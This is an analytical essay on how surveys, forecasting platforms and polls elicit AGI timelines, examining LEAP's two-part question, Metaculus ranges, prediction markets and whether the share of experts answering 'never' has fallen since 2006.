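The Forecasting Research Institute put its two-part question about AGI to the LEAP panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the panel's eighth wave. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the expert forecast was a 25% chance by 2039 and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

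To get the overall chance by some year *t*, an analyst has to multiply the two parts:

P(by *t*) = P(before 2100) × P(by *t*, given before 2100).

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation between those years gives an overall median of about 2057, seven years later than the conditional median. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047.

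These results are approximate because they combine the medians of a group, and the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median date. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25%, 75% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in LEAP, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the panelists' overall chances for 2050 are 24%, 60% and 15%, with a median of 24%. Multiplying the medians works much better if the people who most doubt AGI also give the latest dates, which seems likely.

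The conditional dates also give every panelist equal influence. Someone who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving before 2100 affects the median year as much as someone who gives it 99%, although her date describes a future she hardly expects. If *pᵢ* is a panelist's chance of AGI before 2100 and *Gᵢ*(*t*) is her conditional chance by year *t*, the group's average forecast, given arrival before 2100, is

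Σ *pᵢGᵢ*(*t*) / Σ *pᵢ*.

This gives less weight to the doubters' dates. If those dates are late, the average forecast would reach 50% earlier than it would if everyone counted equally. The institute could avoid this by working out each person's overall curve before combining the curves.

A median of 80% is also compatible with very different average levels of doubt. At least half of the experts gave AGI before 2100 a probability of 80% or less, leaving at least 20% unassigned. If the rest were certain of AGI before 2100, the average unassigned probability could be as low as 10%. If half the experts gave AGI no chance by then, the average could be as high as 60%.

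Experts have disagreed widely on other LEAP questions. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Judging from the figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and a quarter gave 30% or less. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in forecasts across all the questions in the panel's first report to disagreement between experts, and half to each expert's own uncertainty. If the AGI question is similar, some experts must be far more doubtful than the median expert.

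### What the other 20% contains

The median expert's remaining 20% covers "never", AGI after 2100, a capable system that nobody sells or that costs too much to run, and a system that most panelists don't recognise as AGI. The answers don't show how much of the 20% is "never", and estimating that share from the dates requires a further assumption. One possible assumption is that, if AGI is coming at all, it has the same chance of arriving in each year after 2050 that begins without it. The combined figures for 2050, 2065 and 2100 then fit a probability of about 12% for "never" and 8% for dates after 2100. If the yearly chance instead falls slowly over the decades, the same figures fit a zero probability of "never".

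The arguments people give for low forecasts could help show whether they mean "after 2100" or "never", since some obstacles only delay AGI and others prevent it. Hadshar summarises the arguments for late dates that teams gave in the 2022 tournament. Many describe delays, such as a shortage of training data, economic downturns, wars and deliberate slowdowns. Others could rule AGI out, including an extinction-level catastrophe, an unforeseen technical barrier and the possibility, raised by one team, that we live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI. Hadshar doesn't report how much weight each argument carried, but most of them would support "after 2100" at least as well as "never".

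### A question with one judge

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had run the 2012–13 survey with Müller, would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. Only a minority of the 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) answered this question. The table shows their median answers.

| Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Left over |
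|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 15% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% | 13% |

Having Bostrom as the only judge avoids counting votes, but forecasters then have to predict his standards too. He might accept a system that most researchers would reject, or remain unconvinced after most of them had accepted one. He was born in 1973, so he is also very unlikely to be alive in 2100. A forecaster who took the wording literally could have given a lower probability for that reason, although medians of 75% to 87% suggest that few did.

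The leftover probability depends heavily on this indirect wording. From November 2022 to February 2023, after the tournament, the institute asked participants directly for the probability of AGI by 2070, and the median superforecaster said 13%. Yet the superforecasters in this survey who had also answered the Bostrom question had given a higher probability, 21%, that he would affirm AGI by 2050. Read literally, the direct answers allow up to an 87% chance that AGI is never developed, while the answers about Bostrom allow at most 25%.

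Several differences could explain the gap. The later survey used a demanding definition of AGI: cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Its respondents had no incentive to be accurate and didn't discuss their answers. It included 78 superforecasters, compared with about 30 for the Bostrom question. Hadshar notes that forecasters generally gave later dates when the institute asked about AGI directly.

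Some participants also seem to have paid little attention to the end date. The later survey included two questions about the same event, a year in which the world economy grows to more than 115% of its previous peak. The median superforecaster gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070 and a 3% chance by 2100. Among all experts, the medians were 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. An event that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so if the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves. The 2070 question called the event "transformative AI", which may have led people to interpret the two questions differently.

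If forecasters hardly distinguish 2070 from 2100, they may not distinguish 2100 from "ever" either. Some might then have given AGI the same probability if the question had no end date. In that case, their remaining probability would be almost entirely for "never", whereas analysts assume it includes some chance that AGI arrives after 2100. The institute could test this by randomly assigning half of a panel an end date of 2100 and the other half 2200.

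Neither group's track record shows whose estimate for the years after 2100 is more trustworthy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of AI over the following period and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had. This is a reason to suspect that the superforecasters' 2022 dates were too late, but it is much weaker evidence that they were wrong to leave 25% for the years after 2100, because a forecaster can underestimate progress over the next few years and still be right about a permanent obstacle.

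### When the panel decides the answer

LEAP's use of its own panel as a judge had already caused a dispute in 2025, over a question about progress by the end of 2030. The question asked panelists to predict what percentage of their colleagues would call that progress "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute's report originally presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

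Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will agree on whether it has, so someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely might answer 100%, and someone who thinks it 49% likely might answer 0%.

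The best answer depends on how the institute scores it, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works out with an example. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 49 out of 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and about 11 to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP uses squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the possible results. Her best answer is therefore

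23% × 49 + 77% × 11 ≈ 20 panelists, or 35%.

So she should answer 35% although she believes 23%. Conversely, a panelist who expected the same votes and gave the published average of 23% as her best answer would think rapid progress only about 5% likely.

Hardly anyone would do this calculation in the middle of a survey, and titotal suspects that many panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question in this way. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what panelists were supposed to estimate. If panelists interpreted the question differently, rewording the report would not establish what the 23% means.

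The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. They now give 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The institute defended the format, though, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. It could then score a prediction of how the panel would vote, but not a panelist's own opinion. Ezra Karger, its research director, added that someone who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict what the other experts will say. He also thought the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings.

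His point about the stubborn panelist is reasonable, but a prediction about colleagues can't replace the panelist's own view. As titotal points out, someone who expects a well-informed panel and thinks rapid progress is 50% likely gives the same answer as someone who expects the panel to vote at random.

The strongest part of this criticism doesn't apply to the AGI question, because panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, not the share they expect to agree. Bouchard's volcano example isn't a problem for this format either, because the chance that most volcanologists will report an eruption is almost the same as the chance of an eruption.

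AGI is less clear-cut than an eruption, so the panel's judgement still matters. Let *a* be the chance that a majority agrees AGI exists if it does, and *b* the chance that a majority says so if it doesn't. Then

P(majority agrees) = P(AGI) × *a* + (1 − P(AGI)) × *b*.

Someone who answers 80% and expects the panel to be right 90% of the time either way (*a* = 90%, *b* = 10%) must think AGI has an 87.5% chance of arriving before 2100. Someone who gives the same answer but expects the panel to be too ready to say AGI has arrived (*a* = 99%, *b* = 30%) must think the chance is only 72%. Even with these fairly mild doubts about the panel, an answer of 80% could therefore mean a probability of "no AGI before 2100" anywhere from about 12% to 28%.

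This also affects the dates, because a majority may take years to accept a new system. A panelist who expects agreement in 2050 might expect AGI itself in 2045. In its heading for the result, the institute nevertheless writes that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100, and it mentions the panel's agreement only in the text below. The institute had corrected a larger version of this mistake a few months earlier.

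For the 2030 question, titotal recommended asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, then for the chance that the panel would choose it. The institute could score only the second answer, but comparing the two would show how much people trust the panel. The same pair of questions would work for AGI.

### An open end at 2199

The forecasting platform Metaculus lets people draw a whole probability curve. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) uses tests rather than a panel to decide the result. A single system must pass them all, including a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine. The question closes on 24 December 2199, but its range has an open upper end, so forecasters can place some probability beyond that date.

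Metaculus lets question writers leave the ends of a question's range open or closed. Its *Question writing* recommends an open end if there is even a small chance that the answer will fall outside the range. A reply to jkraybill in *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API* explains that with a closed upper end, the cumulative probability has to reach 100% at the last date. Someone who believes AGI will never be developed would then have no correct forecast to enter.

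| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the curve | Beyond 2199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | 1,437 | January 2032 | 2027–2043 | 2.7% |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 1,499 | April 2030 | 2026–2038 | 1.7% |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 1,741 | July 2032 | 2027–2041 | 1.4% |

By 15 March 2026, the median had moved slightly, to September 2032, according to a copy of the question kept by Longterm Wiki. The share beyond 2199 can fall even when the median moves to a later date, as happened between February and August 2025, when the median rose by more than two years.

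The 1.4% is an upper limit on the combined forecast's probability of never, since it also includes AGI arriving in the 2200s or later. It is much smaller than LEAP's 20%, partly because it allows an extra century for AGI to arrive. The two groups also had different reasons for taking part and forecast different milestones. If the 1.4% is an average across forecasters, 24 people who were certain of "never" could account for all of it, even if the other 1,717 were certain that AGI would arrive before the 2200s.

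The scoring may keep such people away. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a "peer score", which compares a forecaster's result with everyone else's. If a system passes the tests in 2032, the question resolves and anyone who put most of her probability beyond 2199 does badly. If no system ever passes, she gets no credit until the end of 2199, so she can lose points in her lifetime but can't gain any. In *Numerical question updates*, Metaculus mentioned that it might award points only at a question's end date, even if the event happened early. That would treat both sides equally, but nobody would receive a score on this question for more than 170 years.

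The drawing tool can also discourage forecasters from giving "never" a high probability. When Metaculus published those updates, forecasters couldn't set the out-of-range percentage themselves. The software calculated it from the part of their curve that lay outside the range, and each curve had to be a single logistic hump. Suppose a forecaster wanted a median of 2050 and a 10% chance of "after 2199 or never". On an ordinary time axis, a logistic curve that fits both numbers is so wide that it puts a quarter of the probability before about 1975, so she would have to change one of them. Metaculus expected a later update to allow several humps, which would let a forecaster place one beyond the range and keep the rest of her curve narrow.

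### Markets with near deadlines

On a prediction market, people often trade contracts with much nearer deadlines. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company announces AGI by the end of 2027, and it trades at 10 cents. Traders as a group then put the chance of "not by then" at roughly 90%. Because a trader who expects AGI in 2028 and one who thinks it impossible can both bet on "no" and get paid, the 90% is almost useless as a measure of the chance that AGI will never be developed.

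A series of contracts for 2027, 2030 and 2040 would show more of the curve, as a fixed-years survey does, and the price of "no" on the 2040 contract would set the upper limit on the probability of "never". A later final deadline would make that limit tighter but the price less reliable. A trader who is sure that AGI won't arrive within ten years can buy "no" at 95 cents and collect $1 at the end, but that return of about half a percent a year is less than she would earn in a savings account. She therefore has little reason to correct a "yes" price that is a few cents too high, so the market can understate the chance that AGI won't arrive by the deadline.

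Manifold, a site where people mostly bet with play money, copied the Metaculus question but ended the range at 2100. In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed an expected date of 2036. If that date is an ordinary average in which "not by 2100" counts as 2100, traders could be giving that outcome a chance of at most about 14%, even if they expected AGI to arrive immediately otherwise. If the other possibilities averaged 2033, the chance would be about 5%. A reader who sees only "2036" can't tell whether traders see a small chance of "never" or just expect AGI slightly later, because both make the average later.

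### Two questions or one curve

The 2022 tournament had a question with no end date, as well as the questions about Bostrom's verdict by fixed years. Forecasters gave the dates by which they saw a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of "advanced AI", a system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and learning an old Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' median dates were 2035, 2060 and 2120.

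A straight line between the last two dates gives an 80% chance by 2100, fairly close to the 75% that superforecasters gave for Bostrom affirming AGI by then. On the date question, 15 of the remaining 20 percentage points fall between 2100 and 2120, which leaves at most 5% for "never". On the Bostrom question, all of the remaining 25% could be "never". Advanced AI was probably the easier milestone, which would explain part of the difference. Still, anyone who gave "never" more than 5% had no correct date to enter for 95%.

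A two-part question avoids this problem. The respondent states her doubt that AGI will arrive by the horizon as a separate number, so it doesn't depend on the tail of a curve or on her willingness to name a distant year. Her answers to the two parts also can't contradict each other as long as her dates are in order, whereas people given a list of fixed years sometimes contradict themselves by giving probabilities that fall over time.

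The second part is harder to answer because people must set aside the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive in time. Ines, the respondent from the earlier example, should answer 75% and then 2052. If she overlooks the condition and gives her overall median of 2060, an analyst who multiplies the two parts will count her doubt twice and credit her with a 37.5% chance by 2060, when she believes 50%. Researchers could catch this mistake by showing each person the overall curve that their answers imply and asking whether it looks right.

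Readers can also overlook the condition attached to a forecast. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who monitor global risks, estimated when AI would become much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no slowdown or catastrophe gets in the way. Individual estimates led to a range of 2028 to 2050, with a central date of 2039. Readers can infer little from that date about whether such AI will arrive unless they also know how likely the condition is to hold. If it had a 60% chance of holding, the overall chance by 2039 could be anything from 30% to 70%, depending on how likely the forecasters thought such AI was in the other 40% of futures. The condition also excludes slowdowns and catastrophes, which are two of the main reasons for answering "never".

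Metaculus now offers a format that combines a yes-or-no "parent" question with a "child" question whose answer is a date or number. Forecasters draw one curve for the child question if the parent's answer is "yes" and another if it is "no". With "Will AGI arrive before 2100?" as the parent, the "yes" branch could ask for the date, as LEAP does. The "no" branch could also ask for the date, with a range that starts in 2100 and has an open upper end.

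A survey could do the same thing more simply with a third part: "If AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, how likely is it to ever arrive?" Ines's first answer leaves a 25% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. She gives 10 of those 25 points to later dates, so she would answer 40%, which leaves 15% for never. Nobody could score the third answer, but the organisers could still score the first two parts as they do now, and each panelist would need only a few more seconds to separate "never" from "later".

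## Whether fewer experts say "never" than in 2006

Few surveys have separated "never" from "later", so it is hard to tell whether experts have become less likely to say "never". The share who say it appears to have fallen, from 41% at Dartmouth in 2006 to about 0.5% in the 2023 ESPAI.

The table lists these two figures with the results of other expert surveys from the same twenty years. Some percentages in its last column are shares of people, while others are the probability that the median respondent left unassigned.

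| Year | Who answered | Milestone | Format | "Never" offered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 123 voters at Dartmouth | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | One choice from a list of dates | Yes | 41% of people |
| 2011 | 35 people at a machine intelligence conference | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Years for 10%, 50% and 90% | Yes, in the instructions | 14% of people, at 90% |
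| 2012–13 | Four expert groups, 170 responses | Most human professions | Years for 10%, 50% and 90% | Yes, as a box | 1.2%, 4.1% and 16.5% of responses, at 10%, 50% and 90% |
| 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | Superintelligence | One choice from a list of dates | Yes | 25% of people |
| 2016 | ESPAI, fixed-years half | Every task, better and more cheaply | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | No | 70% probability unassigned after 40 years |
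| 2017 | 200 authors from AI conferences | Most human professions | List of dates for 10%, 50% and 90% | Yes | Under half of people, at 90% |
| 2019 | 296 authors from AI conferences | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Fixed years or fixed probabilities | No | Headline results give dates only |
| 2022 | ESPAI, 738 people | Every task, better and more cheaply | Fixed years or fixed probabilities | No | Headline results give dates only |
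| 2022 | 12–15 experts in the extinction-risk tournament | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Chance by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | No | 15% probability left over after 2100 |
| 2023 | ESPAI, fixed-years half | Every task, better and more cheaply | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | No | 50% probability unassigned after 40 years |
| 2023 | ESPAI, fixed-probabilities half, 875 people | Every task, better and more cheaply | Years for 10%, 50% and 90%, typed | No | About 0.5% of people, at 90% |
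| 2026 | LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Chance before 2100, then the year | No | 20% probability left over after 2100 |

### A fall, a plateau or a rise

Depending on which are chosen, accurate survey figures can show a fall, a plateau or a rise in the share of experts who say "never". The share appears to fall with 41% for 2006, 16.5% for 2012–13 and 0.5% for 2023. It appears roughly flat with 14% for 2011, 16.5% for 2012–13, 15% for 2022 and 20% for 2026. It appears to rise with 4.1% for 2012–13, followed by the same 15% and 20%. The 2012–13 survey fits all three trends because Müller and Bostrom asked about three levels of probability.

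The 20% for 2026 is the median expert's probability that the panel won't recognise AGI by 2100, not the share of experts who say "never".

Several of the rows can go on one scale, which is the median respondent's chance of the milestone by 2100. In 2012–13 this was about 90%, if "never" ranks after every date. In 2017 it was slightly lower, since the AI experts' median year for a 90% chance was 2109. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave 85%. For 2023, Adamczewski's combined curve for HLMI and FAOL reaches 80% in 2103, and in 2026 the median LEAP expert said 80%. (The 2023 figure depends heavily on the format and the milestone. Researchers who gave years for HLMI reached 90% by 2073.)

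On this scale, doubt may have grown a little since 2012 and hasn't fallen sharply. But the milestones became harder, which should lower the probability experts give to reaching them. Medians also reveal little about a small minority, so the share of experts who think AGI is impossible could have fallen from 10% to 1% with hardly any change in these figures.

### How much of the fall could come from the surveys themselves

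The share of experts answering "never" fell from 41% to 0.5%, or about 40 percentage points. About 24 of those points came between 2006 and 2012–13, and the other 16 by 2023.

Between 2006 and 2012–13, the change in question format probably hid part of the fall in "never" answers. The 2012–13 survey asked for the year by which AGI would be 90% likely, so more than 10% doubt that it would ever be developed was enough for a "never". A "never" vote in 2006 usually required at least 20% doubt, so the same people should have answered "never" more often in 2012–13. If the 2006 voters went by their medians, their answers should be compared with the 4.1% who chose "never" when asked for the year by which AGI would be 50% likely, and the drop is 37 points instead of 24.

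Question wording could account for much of either figure. In 2006, largely the same people chose "never" 27 percentage points less often when the question was about understanding the brain's architecture. The 2012–13 question was about most professions, so it also didn't require "every aspect".

Who was surveyed also affects the result. Participants in the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 responses in 2012–13. If none of them answered "never", all 28 "never" answers at the 90% level came from the other 98 responses, a rate of 29% instead of 16.5%. The choice of participants could then explain 12 points of the drop. At the 50% level, the same calculation gives 7% instead of 4.1%, a difference of 3 points.

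Differences in wording and sample could therefore together account for the whole 24-point drop, or about 30 points of the 37-point one. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether moving from "every aspect" to "most professions" has as large an effect as moving to the brain's architecture. A few more replies could account for the remaining 7 points. If 13 of the roughly 379 people who didn't reply in 2012–13 had answered "never" at 50%, the share would have been 11%.

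By 2023, the "never" box was gone. If the 875 researchers had been as doubtful as the 2012–13 respondents, about 144 would have typed "never" as the year for a 90% chance, but only about four did. Any other doubters might have left the answer blank or named a year they didn't believe in. Blanks can't explain much of the gap, since only about 3% of all the answers about milestones were incomplete. Late dates could explain more, because up to 15% of the 875, or about 130 people, gave a date more than 100 years away.

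So the missing box could account for all 16 points, but only if nearly everyone who named such a late date doubted the milestone would ever be reached, or if many doubters named nearer dates. A text field seems unlikely to have had that large an effect, especially since ESPAI's milestone was stricter. Some of this second drop probably reflects a change in opinion or in who answered, since Müller and Bostrom's sample, unlike ESPAI's, included a group from a philosophy conference.

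The best evidence for a real fall comes from the two surveys that asked respondents to choose one answer from a list. At Dartmouth in 2006, 41% chose "never", compared with 25% of AAAI fellows in 2016. If both groups had been random samples of experts, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. The fellows were also asked about superintelligence, a higher bar, which should have raised their share.

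Neither the Dartmouth voters, who included several dozen students, nor the fellows were a random sample. The last date range offered to the fellows was very wide, which probably drew votes away from "never". The Dartmouth question required "every aspect" of intelligence, which may also have raised its "never" figure. A real fall in "never" answers between 2006 and 2016 is plausible, but its size is unknown.

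### Going back to the same people

One way to avoid these problems is to ask the same people the same question twice. Baobao Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019, when they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to an earlier forecast made in the same framing. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the year by which the group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change wasn't statistically significant.

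This is the opposite of what we would expect if disbelief were collapsing. Over the same period, the forecast from newly contacted researchers moved only from 2058 to 2060, although they were asked about an easier milestone than the 2016 respondents were.

A later median can come from more belief in "never", from later dates, or from both. If the panel's curve had roughly the shape of the 2016 answers and reached 50% in 2062, it would reach about 64% by 2076. If everyone then added about a 22% chance of "never" and reduced their other probabilities proportionally, the 2076 figure would fall to 50%. The whole shift could therefore come from a large rise in doubt about *whether* HLMI will arrive, or from a 14-year delay with no extra doubt.

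The published curves can't distinguish "never" from "very late", because they are gamma curves, which always reach 100%. *Forecasting AI Progress* acknowledges that this assumption is strictly wrong and advises care in reading the far end of the curves.

The panel is also much too small for a count of "never" answers to be useful. Only people given fixed probabilities could type the word. If they were half of the 49 and typed it as rarely as in 2023, the expected number of "never" answers would be about 0.1. Even at ten times that rate, it would be about one.

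### Going back with the same questions

Katja Grace repeated her 2016 survey in 2022 with the same wording but mostly new people. According to the Asterisk magazine article *Through a Glass Darkly*, about 45 of the 740 respondents had also taken part in 2016. Comparing their answers across the two surveys would provide a second panel almost as large as Zhang's.

| Date for even odds | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
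|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, so someone who looked only at FAOL in 2022 could have reported growing scepticism. In 2023 it moved 48 years earlier.

A change in who took part is unlikely to explain the shift between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues surveyed people from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, but the opinions of people from the original two, who made up 58% of the 2023 sample, were very similar to those of the full group.

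These results are much less informative about "never". To check that the dates had really changed, Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test on the half who gave years. This test compares averages after dropping the most extreme answers at both ends, so a few enormous numbers don't distort the result. Since the cleaning rules had turned "never" into an enormous number, the test discards the "never" answers. It shows that the middle of the group expected HLMI sooner, but not whether fewer people ruled it out.

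It is also impossible to tell from the average answers how many people typed "never" in 2022, because "never" was replaced that year with a number no larger than another respondent's forecast.

Blank answers add some further doubt. The share of incomplete answers about milestones rose from 1.5% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. That is small, but it is several times the share who typed "never" for HLMI. If some doubters had switched from typing "never" to leaving the 90% field empty, the count of "never" answers would fall even if the number of doubters did not.

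Answers about fixed years give better evidence that scepticism declined in a broad sense. Surveys in 2016 and 2023 used the same definition and question format, and the median probability that HLMI would not arrive within 40 years fell from 70% to 50%. However, the whole drop could come from people who already expected HLMI eventually and now expect it sooner.

### LEAP's returning panelists

The Forecasting Research Institute has answers from a larger group of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. They forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants changed their forecasts little. About 15% raised theirs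 by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

The impact question was the first that LEAP had repeated, so there are no earlier answers about AGI to compare. Answers about impact are a poor substitute. A panelist who compared AI to the credit card in 2025 and to electricity in 2026 could have thought both times that AGI is impossible, because electricity changed the world without matching human abilities. Conversely, someone certain of AGI by 2060 might expect only modest effects by 2040.

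### Polls of the public that offer "never"

No expert survey about AGI from 2025 or 2026 in the table offered "never" as an answer. Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey asked whether digital minds would ever exist, but that is a different milestone. Pollsters have offered "never" to the public, and the share who chose it ranged from almost nobody to a majority.

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults that autumn when "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, would be developed. They could choose "already exists", one of five ranges of years, "never" or "not sure". "Very few" chose "never", either for this milestone or for "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public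 Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

Respondents first read that several named companies were working on such systems, which may have made them less likely to choose "never". In the same poll, 15% said that something would prevent expert-level AI from being developed, and 23% said so about superhuman AI. A few of them may have expected the obstacle to be temporary, but the rest should also have chosen "never", and it is odd to describe 15% or 23% as "very few". A separate question asked whether anyone *should* develop such AI, and 30% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, which could be misreported as a forecast.

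The poll gives mixed evidence on whether people who know more about AI are less sceptical. Bryson Gillette tested what respondents knew about current AI, and 8% of the high scorers thought that something would prevent expert-level AI, compared with 26% of the low scorers. But the figure was 25% among people who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge, compared with 12% among those who claimed only a basic understanding. The test is also partly circular, because people lose points if they don't believe that AI already has some of its current abilities, and such people are more likely to doubt that it will get much further.

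Three weeks later, YouGov asked 1,770 US adults about AI for Yahoo. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) reports that 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". However, 64% also thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can, and 63% that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both "never surpass" and "too advanced to control" likely, although the two statements are hard to reconcile, if not strictly contradictory.

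The polls were less than a month apart, so time explains little of the difference between "very few" and 61%. Respondents to the first poll had to pick one answer from "never" and six dated options. In the second, they judged each statement separately and could call all of them likely. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, whatever the content.

In a third format, YouGov asks people to choose the statement they most agree with. According to Our World in Data, one option in the US version is "Robots will never be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans". In Britain, YouGov found that 20% thought robots would never do so, and TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) reports 19% for a later poll in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The share of Britons who say "never" seems to have been stable, at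 least when the question is about robots.

Age has opposite effects in the British and American results. In the earlier British poll, people over 55 were more than twice as likely as young people to say "never". In the American poll, only 9% of people 55 and over thought something would prevent expert-level AI, compared with 20% of younger adults. Perhaps older people are more likely to think machines can't match humans, and younger people are more likely to think someone will stop machines from doing so. This is only a guess, because the polls also differ in country, year and milestone.

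GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 2,000 Americans, asked in 2018 about fixed years, gave an average chance of 80% that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by 2068. Their average probability of "never" was therefore at most 20%. For people with a degree in computer science or engineering, the limit was 31%. Technical training was associated with more room for doubt in this survey, as self-described expertise was in 2025.

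### Sceptics' reasons in 2026

AI progress in 2026 could have changed sceptics' reasons without changing their answers. LEAP provides a little evidence about that progress. In spring 2026, its panelists forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that the best AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

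That is awkward for anyone who said "never" because they thought progress was about to stall. It is less awkward for those who think computers lack a kind of understanding, since they may never have expected software tasks to be the obstacle. It is unknown whether sceptics of either kind changed their minds. None of the surveys in the table asked the same sceptics for their reasons before and after the advances of 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its spring results doesn't separate the doubters' explanations from everyone else's.

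Müller and Bostrom wrote that it might be worthwhile to repeat their questionnaire later. A new round with the same definition, the same three "never" boxes and the same kinds of respondents would give the first expert figures directly comparable with the original 1.2%, 4.1% and 16.5%. The organisers would need to publish the "never" answers separately for each group this time, and they could add one question, "Why never?", to start recording the reasons.
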